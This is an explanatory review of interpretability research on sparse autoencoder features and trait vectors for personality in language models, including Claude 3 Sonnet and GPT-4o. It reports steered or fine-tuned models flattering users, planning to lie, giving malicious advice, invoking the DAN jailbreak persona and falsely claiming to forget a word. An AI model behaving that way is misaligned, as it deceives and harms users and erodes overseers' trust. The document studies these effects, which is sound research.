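# Sparse Autoencoder Features as Building Blocks of Personality and Psychological Concepts in Language Models

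## Features, traits and the claim that pretraining supplies them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person can recognise, called *features*. Some features respond to a particular alphabet or a famous bridge, and others to flattery, sarcasm or fear. When researchers artificially strengthen one of these psychological features, the model's writing often changes to match. These features attract attention because chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude behave as if they had personalities, which nobody programmed explicitly. One explanation is that a language model acquires the components of these personalities while it learns to predict human writing, before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

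### Predicting what people write

Developers build an assistant in stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the network is trained on an enormous body of mostly human-written text and learns to predict each *token* (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. A model that has only been pretrained is called a *base model*, and it just continues documents.

Keeping track of the people in a document can help a network predict the text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months. The story ends with David putting ambition before friendship and writing a lukewarm reference. A glowing reference would have been just as grammatical, but David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of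 it make a lukewarm one more probable. A network that keeps track of both will tend to put more probability on the words that actually come next in stories like this, and pretraining adjusts the network towards whatever improves those probabilities. Keeping track of feelings helps in the same way. As Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one.

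Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, stated the argument in general form and tried it on a toy example, an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article consists of ten propositions by a single author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles without labeling who wrote them. The network could predict better by inferring the author's type from the opening of an article, and it learned to do so. A linear classifier recovered the type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. That state also influenced what the network produced next. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state of A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of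 the time.

Andreas also describes an older experiment on real text in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One neuron tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. It predicted whether the star rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, although the network was not given any ratings in training. Holding the neuron at an extreme value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

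This explains why pretraining would favor representing traits, but not whether a large network stores something like David's ambition when simpler cues would be enough, or in what form. Andreas claims only that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions.

In *post-training*, developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, then adjust the base model so that the assistant's turns become more helpful and less harmful. They use supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. A base model can play the assistant to some extent without these steps. Marks and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which Askell and others did this by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

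A *persona* is a character with consistent traits that the model can write as, such as Barack Obama or a forum regular. *The Assistant* is the persona in whose voice a post-trained model answers users. Marks and colleagues hold that the model learns many personas in pretraining and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, a view they call the persona selection model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language companion to the study by Sofroniew and colleagues, gives a practical reason to expect the Assistant to draw on pretraining to some extent. Developers cannot specify how the Assistant should behave in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it absorbed about human behaviour.

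### Concepts as directions

At every layer, a language model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the *activation*, which in large models is thousands of numbers long. Each layer takes its input from the *residual stream*, a running vector for each token, and adds its output back to it. Anything a later layer uses normally has to pass through this stream, so it is a natural place to look for concepts.

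The obvious thing to inspect is a single neuron, that is, one number in a layer's vector. It usually turns out to be a poor unit. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for *directions*, fixed patterns across all the numbers at once. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a sum of such patterns, each scaled by how strongly the corresponding concept is present. In the notation of a recent survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,

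$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{d} \rho_j(x)\, w_j ,$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation on the input $x$, $w_j$ is the direction for property $j$ ("is written in French", say), and $\rho_j(x)$ is the amount of that property in the input.

A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a model of human writing presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, the model represents concepts as directions that overlap somewhat, and the resulting interference is tolerable because few concepts are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this effect in very small networks but left open how far it generalises to real ones.

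*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours stored in two dimensions, and Shi and colleagues work out the arithmetic for three unit vectors at 120° to each other. Any two of them have an inner product of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. If only the first concept is present, with strength $t$, reading the activation along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the correct values exactly. But if all three concepts are present at equal strength, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

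A neuron that responds to several concepts does not by itself establish superposition. Shi and colleagues note that when two concepts lie along perpendicular directions rotated 45° from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the directions do not overlap. Concepts also don't all have to be single directions. The survey reports two-dimensional circular layouts for days and months, although researchers still dispute how to interpret them.

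### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the directions in advance. Training an SAE is a way of estimating them from a large sample of activations, with no labels attached. The SAE has two parts. An *encoder* turns the activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths, and a *decoder* turns the list back into an approximation of the activation. In the version of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Monosemanticity*, these are

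$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + a_i), \qquad \hat{x} = f_1(x)\,d_1 + f_2(x)\,d_2 + \dots + f_F(x)\,d_F + b.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The vector $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the vector $e_i$ holds the encoder's weights for that feature. The SAE learns both vectors, along with the constants $a_i$ and $b$. The number of features $F$ normally far exceeds the number of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail.

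Training minimises a loss, which is the average over all the sampled activations of

$$\underbrace{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\big(f_1(x)\,\lVert d_1\rVert + \dots + f_F(x)\,\lVert d_F\rVert\big)}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which sums the strengths of all active features, each multiplied by the length of its direction, $\lVert d_i\rVert$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. With more directions than dimensions, there are many ways to write the same activation as a sum, and the penalty selects among them. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, training could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

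Bricken and colleagues deliberately used a simple encoder because they worried that more powerful methods for this kind of problem might find features that the language model itself cannot access.

The penalty has a side effect, in that it drags all the strengths towards zero, including those of features that belong in the sum. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped it. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero,

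$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\!\left(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})\right),$$

where $z$ is the list of strengths, $W_{enc}$ stacks the encoder's weights for all the features and $b_{pre}$ is a learned constant. The loss is the reconstruction error alone. The designer now chooses the number of active features directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ until it comes out right, and at equal sparsity the reconstructions are better. The same group tackled a more mundane nuisance, the "dead" feature that stops responding to anything during training. Up to 90% of features died when they took no precautions. With a different starting point for the encoder and an extra loss term that gives dead features something to learn, the figure was 7%, even in an SAE with 16 million features trained on OpenAI's GPT-4.

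Sparsity has a consequence that bears on anything one might want to say about personality. Take activations with just two dimensions and a dictionary of three directions, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, all of length one. Suppose the activation is $(3,4)$. There are two exact ways to write it:

$$(3,4) \;=\; 3\,(1,0) + 4\,(0,1) \;=\; 5\,(0.6,0.8).$$

Both descriptions reconstruct the activation with zero error. The summed strengths are $3+4=7$ for the pair and $5$ for the single composite direction, so the penalty is $7\lambda$ against $5\lambda$ and favors the composite. Keeping only the strongest feature ($k=1$) also favors the composite, which reconstructs the activation perfectly, while the better of the two simple directions, $(0,1)$ at strength 4, leaves a squared error of 9. With $k=2$, both descriptions have zero reconstruction error.

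If the first direction carries hostility and the second carries humour, the composite might be labelled "sarcasm". The SAE would then list sarcasm as one feature, although the language model may have computed hostility and humour separately and may never treat the mixture as a unit. The composite can also reduce the sparsity penalty for activations that don't match its proportions. The activation $(3,1)$, which is mostly hostility, has a penalty of $4$ with the two simple directions but only $3.5$ as 2.25 of $(1,0)$ plus 1.25 of the composite, so the humour feature stays off even though the token has some humour. Shi and colleagues describe this general effect, known as absorption, in which one feature for a conjunction incurs a smaller penalty than two for its parts, and the specific feature can displace the general one in some contexts.

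The size of the dictionary limits how many combinations of features can have their own entries. An entry used for a combination is unavailable for anything else, so the combination has to be common enough to justify it. Even so, finding an entry for a trait in an SAE's dictionary does not establish whether the trait is a single unit in the model, and this is only one of several reasons researchers doubt that SAEs find the model's own units.

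### Naming a feature and testing it

Training an SAE produces a numbered list of directions without names. To name them, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages on which a given feature is strongest, and look for what the passages have in common. When there are tens of thousands of features, they usually have another language model read the passages. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, did this for 36,864 features of an SAE trained on SmolLM2, a small open model. For each feature, they gathered the top sixteen passages, marked the token on which the feature was active, and had GPT-5 mini write a short description.

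A direction's effect on the model's output is another clue to what it represents. Multiplying the direction by the weights that convert activations into predictions produces a list of *promoted tokens*, which become more likely when the direction is present. This works for any direction, whether or not it comes from an SAE. In the study by Sofroniew and colleagues, the promoted tokens for a "desperate" direction include "urgent" and "bankrupt".

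Feature labels go wrong in predictable ways. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The automatic grading method then in use still gave a high score to the much broader explanation "stop", because it mostly checked whether an explanation covered the cases where the feature was active and gave little weight to whether it also covered others. Reading only the passages that activate a feature most strongly can also make it look more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. For this reason, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand passages for each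 of several features against the proposed label, covering weak activations as well as strong ones.

A correct label describes when a feature is on, but the feature may still have no effect on the language model's output. An SAE learns only from activations, so it might have picked up a regularity in the text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues tested the Arabic feature by subtracting its contribution from the activation and letting the rest of the model run, and found that predictions of Arabic characters got worse. They also held the feature at its maximum after a prompt that counted from one to ten, to check that the model's continuation changed in line with the label.

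Interventions of this type go by the name of *steering*. The basic operation, as *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) writes it, is

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v ,$$

where $x$ is the activation at some layer, $v$ is the direction under test and $\alpha$ is a number that sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model's writing towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away. For an SAE feature with direction $d_i$, pinning the strength at a chosen value $c$ amounts to adding $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i$, and $c=0$ removes the feature. Since activations differ in size from layer to layer, a bare value of $\alpha$ means little. Sofroniew and colleagues state theirs relative to the average length of the activations at the layer in question, so a strength of 0.5 is a push half as long as a typical activation.

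*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) shows the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, using a direction for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When the topic was a diet of nothing but dessert, the model called it a great idea with $\alpha=2$, but with $\alpha=-2$ it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat.

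Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, which helps in judging how much a result like that proves. It is a weak claim that someone can read a concept off the activations. It is a much stronger claim that changing the direction changes behaviour through the expected pathway, and steering provides evidence about this. At the top of their scale, an account of the model in terms of features has to predict the outcome of interventions that weren't used to build it. Most work on traits falls in the middle of this scale.

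### Trait vectors

The sycophancy direction in Llama 2 did not come from an SAE. It is a *trait vector*, and the recipe for one is short. Collect activations $b_j$ from text that shows the trait and activations $a_i$ from text that does not, average each set, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j=1}^{n_B} b_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i=1}^{n_A} a_i .$$

The Llama 2 study took its activations from contrasting answers to multiple-choice questions. Current practice is to have the model write the text. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) has the model answer one set of prompts that induces the trait and another that suppresses it. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behavior before the activations are averaged. This method produces a vector for every layer and token position, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for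 Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the last step as choosing one of these candidates. For emotions, which have no single opposite, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations over stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions they studied.

Trait vectors and SAE features are both directions that can be used to steer a model, but they are found differently. To get a trait vector, a researcher chooses a trait, such as sycophancy, collects text that shows it and text that doesn't, and subtracts the model's activations on one set from those on the other. This produces a vector even for a made-up trait, and the vector includes any other differences between the two sets, such as length or formality. An SAE is trained without a list of traits. If it has a feature that responds to flattery, that is some evidence about how the model organises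 concepts, because no one chose examples to produce the feature. However, the feature a researcher is looking for may be missing, or may exist only as a dozen narrow variants.

### What the claim amounts to

Extraversion and anxiety are *psychological constructs*, quantities that psychologists infer from behaviour and do not observe directly. People who say that they enjoy parties also tend to say that they talk easily to strangers, and psychologists posit one quantity, extraversion, to account for the pattern. This procedure does not guarantee that any single thing inside the person corresponds to extraversion. Researchers can look inside a language model, but what they find may be ambiguous. A feature for anxiety might be active because the text is an essay about anxiety, because a character in it is anxious, or because the Assistant is about to write in an anxious way. Templeton and colleagues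 warn that a model can know about lies, and be capable of lying, without lying to anyone. Sofroniew and colleagues add that finding directions for emotions, even ones that drive behaviour, does not show whether the model feels anything.

The idea that pretraining supplies the parts of an assistant's personality combines three claims: that these parts exist, that they come from pretraining, and that the personality is made of them. Evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the others.

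The existence claim is that a model contains features for traits, emotions and character types, which respond to the right text and change the model's behaviour when someone steers with them. Bricken and colleagues, whose method most of this work follows, left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. One can accept that a sycophancy feature exists, in the sense that it responds to sycophantic text and can be used to steer the model, and still leave that question open.

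The origin claim is that these features date from pretraining. Alternatively, post-training might have built the Assistant from nothing, with internal machinery unrelated to what the model uses for David or Barack Obama. Marks and colleagues argue against this possibility, noting that an SAE trained on a base model usually still works on the post-trained version, and that trait features found in assistants are also active when the model processes ordinary human writing. The second observation is weaker evidence if that model has already been post-trained, because it then shows only that the Assistant and human characters share a feature now. Looking for the feature in the base model is a more direct test. Marks and colleagues also caution that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features created by post-training, in which case researchers would keep finding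 the former and overlooking the latter. Both stages can also contribute. According to Anthropic's summary of the emotion study, the emotion vectors are inherited from pretraining, while post-training shapes how they activate.

Composition is the claim that larger traits consist of smaller features. Marks and colleagues cite an example from Chen and others, who decomposed a trait vector for "evil" into SAE features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. The evidence for this claim is the easiest to overrate, because any vector can be written as a sum of others given enough directions, just as $(3,4)$ is the sum of $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$. Showing that the features are real components of the trait takes further evidence, for instance that each produces its own share of the behaviour under steering, or that each appears separately in text where the larger trait is absent.

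## Claude 3 Sonnet: features for flattery, secrecy and sarcasm

Researchers had found psychological concepts inside neural networks well before anyone trained an SAE on a commercial assistant. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) built the Amazon-review network with the sentiment neuron in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. The network predicted text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. A simple threshold on the neuron separated positive from negative IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy. A classifier that could use all 4,096 neurons reached only 92.88%, so nearly everything the network retained about sentiment was in that one neuron. Radford and colleagues called the reason an open question. They thought it likely that sentiment helps to predict the rest of a review, but added that the type of network they used may favor storing a concept in a single neuron.

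CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, has dozens of neurons for emotions, which Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) catalogued in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to images of words like "joy". More complex emotions break down into sums of a few neurons, each of which raises or lowers the match between an image and the word for the emotion. OpenAI described "intimate" as a soft smile plus hearts minus sickness. Some of the neurons in these sums mostly respond to something other than emotion. A neuron for jails contributes to "persecuted", and one for question marks contributes to "curious". *multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's post announcing the work, reports that San Francisco had no neuron of its own and did not decompose into "California" and "city" either. The researchers suspected that CLIP stored it as a direction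 or in some more complicated form.

### Three dictionaries for one layer

Researchers use SAEs to look for directions of that kind. Before Templeton and colleagues published their study in May 2024, researchers had tried SAEs only on much smaller language models, and it was unclear whether they would work on a commercial one. The team chose Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, in the post-trained form that customers used. They recorded the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts, and trained three SAEs on it, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

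On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The larger dictionaries had more dead features, meaning features that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead features was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features.

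The SAEs' training text resembled part of Claude's pretraining data and contained no conversations in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format of post-training. The example passages for each feature come from public collections of text, and many are clearly film subtitles or forum posts. Because there were millions of features to search, the team usually looked for relevant ones by giving the model a prompt about a concept and checking which features were most active. They often discarded features that were also active on a contrasting prompt.

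### Steering with one feature

Templeton and colleagues steered the model by fixing a feature at a multiple of the highest strength it reached on the SAE's training text. They did this at every token and left unchanged the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Interesting results usually required strengths outside the natural range, and most experiments used multiples between −10 and 10. At multiples of around 100, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. The team suspects that a concept normally activates several related features at once, so a single feature must be unnaturally strong to have a comparable effect. If so, even a fairly specific trait depends on several features.

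The smallest dictionary has a feature for sycophantic praise. It activates on the speech of fictional courtiers and henchmen, who toast the Emperor Nero, tell a master that his wisdom is unquestionable or address someone as "your Czarness". Templeton and colleagues wrote to Claude as a user who claimed to have just invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally replied that the phrase was an old idiom, dating to at least the 1800s. With the feature set to five times its maximum, Claude called the saying "brilliant and insightful" and the user "an unmatched genius", and said it was humbled to be in the user's presence. It also no longer corrected the user. The feature therefore changed the content of the answer as well as its tone, and made the Assistant speak like the fictional courtiers.

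A second feature, for secrecy or discreetness, responds to talk of black-ops teams, to the line "Blood must flow only in the shadows", and to forum comments about secret court orders and pseudonymous donations. When the team pinned it at five times its maximum and let Claude reason in a scratchpad before answering, Claude planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. Lying goes further than the label, since someone who donates under a pseudonym is being discreet without harmfully deceiving anybody. The example passages don't show whether strengthening this feature should produce more tact or more lying.

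The largest dictionary has a feature for sarcastic praise. The feature's top passages are mostly forum replies, such as a complaint that someone's massive intellect is wasted on the site, and "Your brain is so big that it sticks out from your ears!" Much of the wording would suit sincere flattery, so the feature appears to respond to the insincerity. The sarcasm and flattery features don't establish that Claude keeps flattery and mockery apart, because they come from different dictionaries and at least one of the flattery feature's own passages ("your Czarness") is hard to take as sincere. Templeton and colleagues describe their sycophancy features as causal in general, but the steered reply they print is for sycophantic praise, so the evidence for the sarcasm feature is the text that activates it.

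*Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes a feature for inner conflict, which turned up in a study of a small lie. When asked to forget a word, Claude claimed it had, but a model of this type cannot forget a word that is still in the conversation. The feature was active just before this reply. On ordinary text, it responds to people who are torn between choices. When the researchers pinned it at twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer, as its label would suggest. The conflict result is more surprising, since a conflicted character might just as well stick to the lie.

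Steering Claude toward a behavior doesn't always turn off its usual objections to it, apparently. With a feature for hatred and slurs set to twenty times its maximum activation, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself as "a deplorable bot". Templeton and colleagues found this unnerving and thought it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts".

These examples were selected, and the study gives no success rate for steering with randomly chosen features, so it shows that some features have the expected effects but not how common this is. The study uses random samples only to test how well features can be explained. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

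The team also compared steering with seven features to steering with trait vectors built from the same one or two pairs of examples used to find the features. The vectors worked about as well as the features for gender bias and agreement. Only the features worked for the other five concepts, which included secrecy and sycophancy. However, the team had chosen these seven features because steering with them had already succeeded, and trait vectors are normally built from far more examples. The team says that vectors built from more data may work as well as the features or better.

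### Removing a feature that is already active

Holding a feature at five times its maximum puts the model in a state that never arises in normal use. Switching off a feature that is already active disturbs the model less and is a better guide to its normal behavior. Templeton and colleagues did this with a short text in which John says "I want to be alone right now", followed by "John feels". Claude has to infer John's state of mind to prefer "sad" to "happy".

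They first estimated each feature's contribution with a quantity called attribution,

$$A_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x\big(\ell_{\text{sad}} - \ell_{\text{happy}}\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the score the model gives a word before it converts scores into probabilities. The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how the lead of "sad" over "happy" changes with small changes to the activation, so $A_i$ approximates how much of that lead would vanish without feature $i$. Then they actually set each active feature to zero and measured the change. Two features came out on top by either measure. One responds to people who want to be by themselves, and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other responds to sadness and grief, and was active on "John feels", before the model had written any emotion word.

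This example is modest, but it is close to what the pretraining story requires. The model represented what a character wanted and how he probably felt, and both representations affected the next word. The example is not yet evidence about the Assistant's own manner.

The exercise also showed that how active a feature is can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Across this text and one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, attribution had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured effect of removing a feature, compared with only 0.12 for how active the feature was. The most active features on the John text included one for the "be" in "want to be" and one for the word "alone", neither of which does much to explain why the model chose "sad".

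### Asking Claude about itself

One feature in the smallest dictionary is active on a wide range of chat prompts. In ordinary text it responds to mentions of assistants and to labelled speakers in a dialogue, such as "Host:", "Secretary:" or "NPC:" (a minor character in a game). Templeton and colleagues speculate that it is an important part of how Claude represents the Assistant. When asked who it was, Claude normally answered that it was an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic. When the researchers set the feature to minus two times its maximum, Claude answered, "I am a person who is here to help you." Claude still offered to help, so this feature can't be the whole of the persona. The result is also harder to interpret than the others because the encoder never produces negative values.

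The team then asked Claude questions such as "How do you feel?" and "What's going on in your head?", and listed the most active features after filtering out those that were also active when the question was about the weather. The list reads like an index to fiction about robots. It includes features for

- androids and cyborgs
- an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control
- ghosts, souls and angels
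- being trapped inside something like a bottle
- fictional characters who realise they are fictional
- employees in service jobs
- people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it
- statements that machines have no consciousness or emotions.

Templeton and colleagues conclude that Claude's representation of its own persona draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised. They also warn against inferring goals or awareness from the list of features. A feature for dangerous AI could be active because Claude is about to say it is trained to be harmless, and features for emotions could be active because it is about to deny having any.

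The question about the weather controls for the chat format but not for the topic. Asking any chatbot how it feels raises the subject of machines and feelings, so a third-person story in which someone asks a robot the same thing might activate many of the same features. The list also ranks features by how strongly they activate, which was a poor guide to their effect in the John and Kobe Bryant texts. The list is therefore much better evidence of which concepts are present when Claude answers such questions than of what shapes the answers.

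### Feature splitting

The three dictionaries describe the same activations, so one can compare how finely each divides a concept. San Francisco, which had been hard to analyze in CLIP, has one feature in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. In this pattern, called *feature splitting*, a small SAE uses a single direction for a family of related activations, while a larger one has enough entries to give members of the family their own, more specific directions, which are similar to the original. Larger dictionaries also contain new kinds of features. The two larger ones have a group of features about earthquakes near the San Francisco features, but no comparable group was found there in the smallest.

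How many pieces a concept comes in therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Deception may be a case of this. The features that Templeton and colleagues list under that heading include

- people who trick others
- institutions that mislead the public
- getting close to someone for an ulterior motive
- biding one's time until the right moment.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" does not trace these features back to a single broader feature, so they could just as well be separate concepts listed under the same heading. The San Francisco example also doesn't settle whether Claude itself uses one unit, two or eleven, and researchers disagree about how much feature splitting undermines the method.

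The size of the dictionary also determines which concepts get their own feature. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the team found that a concept had about a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the text was close to one divided by the number of working features, or roughly once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. Claude can list every London borough, but only about 60% of them had a feature. The model can therefore have a concept without a dedicated feature, and may represent it by combining other features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Rare or subtle traits could be missing from a dictionary for the same reason, although the team did not measure this.

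### When Claude learned these features

The SAEs were trained without any chats, yet features they learned from ordinary text changed how the Assistant spoke. This is good evidence that the Assistant and the characters in human writing share some internal mechanisms. It does not show that these mechanisms formed during pretraining, because the team recorded Claude 3 Sonnet's activations after post-training. Templeton and colleagues consider pretraining the natural source, since the model must have read many stories about betrayal, yes-men and killer robots. This is reasonable, but they did not test it.

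The choice of text also makes the search more likely to find features that look like products of pretraining. A feature active only in chats would almost never have been active on the SAEs' training text, so the SAEs were unlikely to learn it. If post-training gave the Assistant some trait with no counterpart in ordinary writing, these dictionaries would probably have missed it. Templeton and colleagues mention that their method also works on the base model, but all the features they present come from the post-trained one. Later researchers obtained activations from before post-training by using models with published training checkpoints.

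## GPT-4o: persona features behind broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on answers to 6,000 ordinary coding requests. The code in the answers had security holes that the answers did not mention. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report that about 20% of responses were malicious, ranging from misogyny to an intent to destroy humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples. It is a good test of the idea that pretraining supplies character types, because nothing in the fine-tuning examples describes a villain, so a model that starts to write like one presumably learned how elsewhere.

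Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect isn't limited to code. They had GPT-4o write roughly 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields (health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science), with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. For a user who gets nosebleeds after using a sauna, the obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends a daily aspirin beforehand to thin the blood. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any one field made GPT-4o misbehave in others, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

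The team's misalignment score is the percentage of answers to 44 open-ended prompts that a grading model judges malicious, illegal or unethical. An answer that expresses a wish for more power counts only if it also shows harmful intent. When the grader marks an answer as incoherent or absurd, the team samples a replacement.

Safety training made little difference to the effect of this kind of fine-tuning, since a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment in o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The training used no bad examples, only a score that was higher when the model's own answers were worse. A score carries much less information than thousands of written answers, so Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is "easy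 to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Some of the written reasoning is consistent with this explanation. The original o3-mini often stated that it was ChatGPT, while the retrained versions sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character that users invented to get around ChatGPT's rules.

### A dictionary from before post-training

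To look for that representation, the team trained an SAE on the base model underlying GPT-4o, because they reasoned that the representations governing how a model generalises probably form in pretraining. They trained it on the middle layer's residual stream, using about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. The SAE has 2.1 million features, of which 64 can be active on any token. The team then applied it, unchanged, to the post-trained GPT-4o and to the fine-tuned versions.

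This design fills a gap in the Claude 3 Sonnet study, which used only activations from a post-trained model. An SAE trained on a base model's activations can learn only directions that help reconstruct them. So if one of its features responds to cruel characters, the base model's activations distinguished such characters before anyone trained the Assistant.

The drawback is that an SAE trained on the base model will describe every later change using features the base model already had, whether or not they describe it well. It is therefore unsurprising to find old features that become more active after fine-tuning. It is more informative if a handful of them control the new behaviour.

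### From 2.1 million features to ten

*Model diffing* means comparing the internal features of a model before and after further training. Wang and colleagues first ran the 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and computed, for each feature $i$,

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}},$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average strength over the tokens. They averaged these differences over nine misaligned models, one for insecure code and eight for obviously wrong advice, and ranked the features. Feature #1 rose the most, #2 the second most, and so on. The top 1,000 became candidates.

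A feature's activation can rise without affecting the model's behaviour, so the team tested the candidates by steering. They added each candidate's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations at every token, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and kept the 40 that raised the misalignment score most. Because some directions make the writing incoherent at strengths where others barely affect it, the team then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 on each of the 40 and used the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten features with the largest effect at those strengths, then tested the effect of subtracting them from the misaligned models' activations.

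| Feature | Label | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | toxic persona | toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | sarcastic advice | satire that recommends reckless or unethical schemes |
| #31 | sarcasm/satire | reports of someone speaking sarcastically |
| #55 | sarcasm in fiction | sarcastic fan fiction and comic dialogue |
| #340 | "what not to do" | mock advice contrary to common sense |
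| #274 | conflict in fiction | fan fiction about popular franchises |
| #401 | miscellaneous fiction | narration of mixed genres |
| #249 | understatement | stories that play down something serious |
| #269 | scathing review | snarky reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
| #573 | first-person narrative | reflective prose and dialogue |

None of the nine features whose activation rose the most is on the list. As in the Claude study, a feature's activity was a poor guide to what it does, and the ranking was useful mainly for narrowing millions of features to a set small enough for the team to test.

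### The toxic persona

Feature #10 has the strongest effect of the ten. In web text it responds most to quotations from morally questionable people. One passage is a transcript of two German servicemen in the Second World War laughing about an air raid on a crowded market square. Another is fan fiction in which a man presents his four-step system for seducing women. The feature stays active over long stretches, and its peaks often fall on unremarkable words, so it seems to track who is speaking more than the particular words. The tokens it promotes include "killing", "assault" and "executions".

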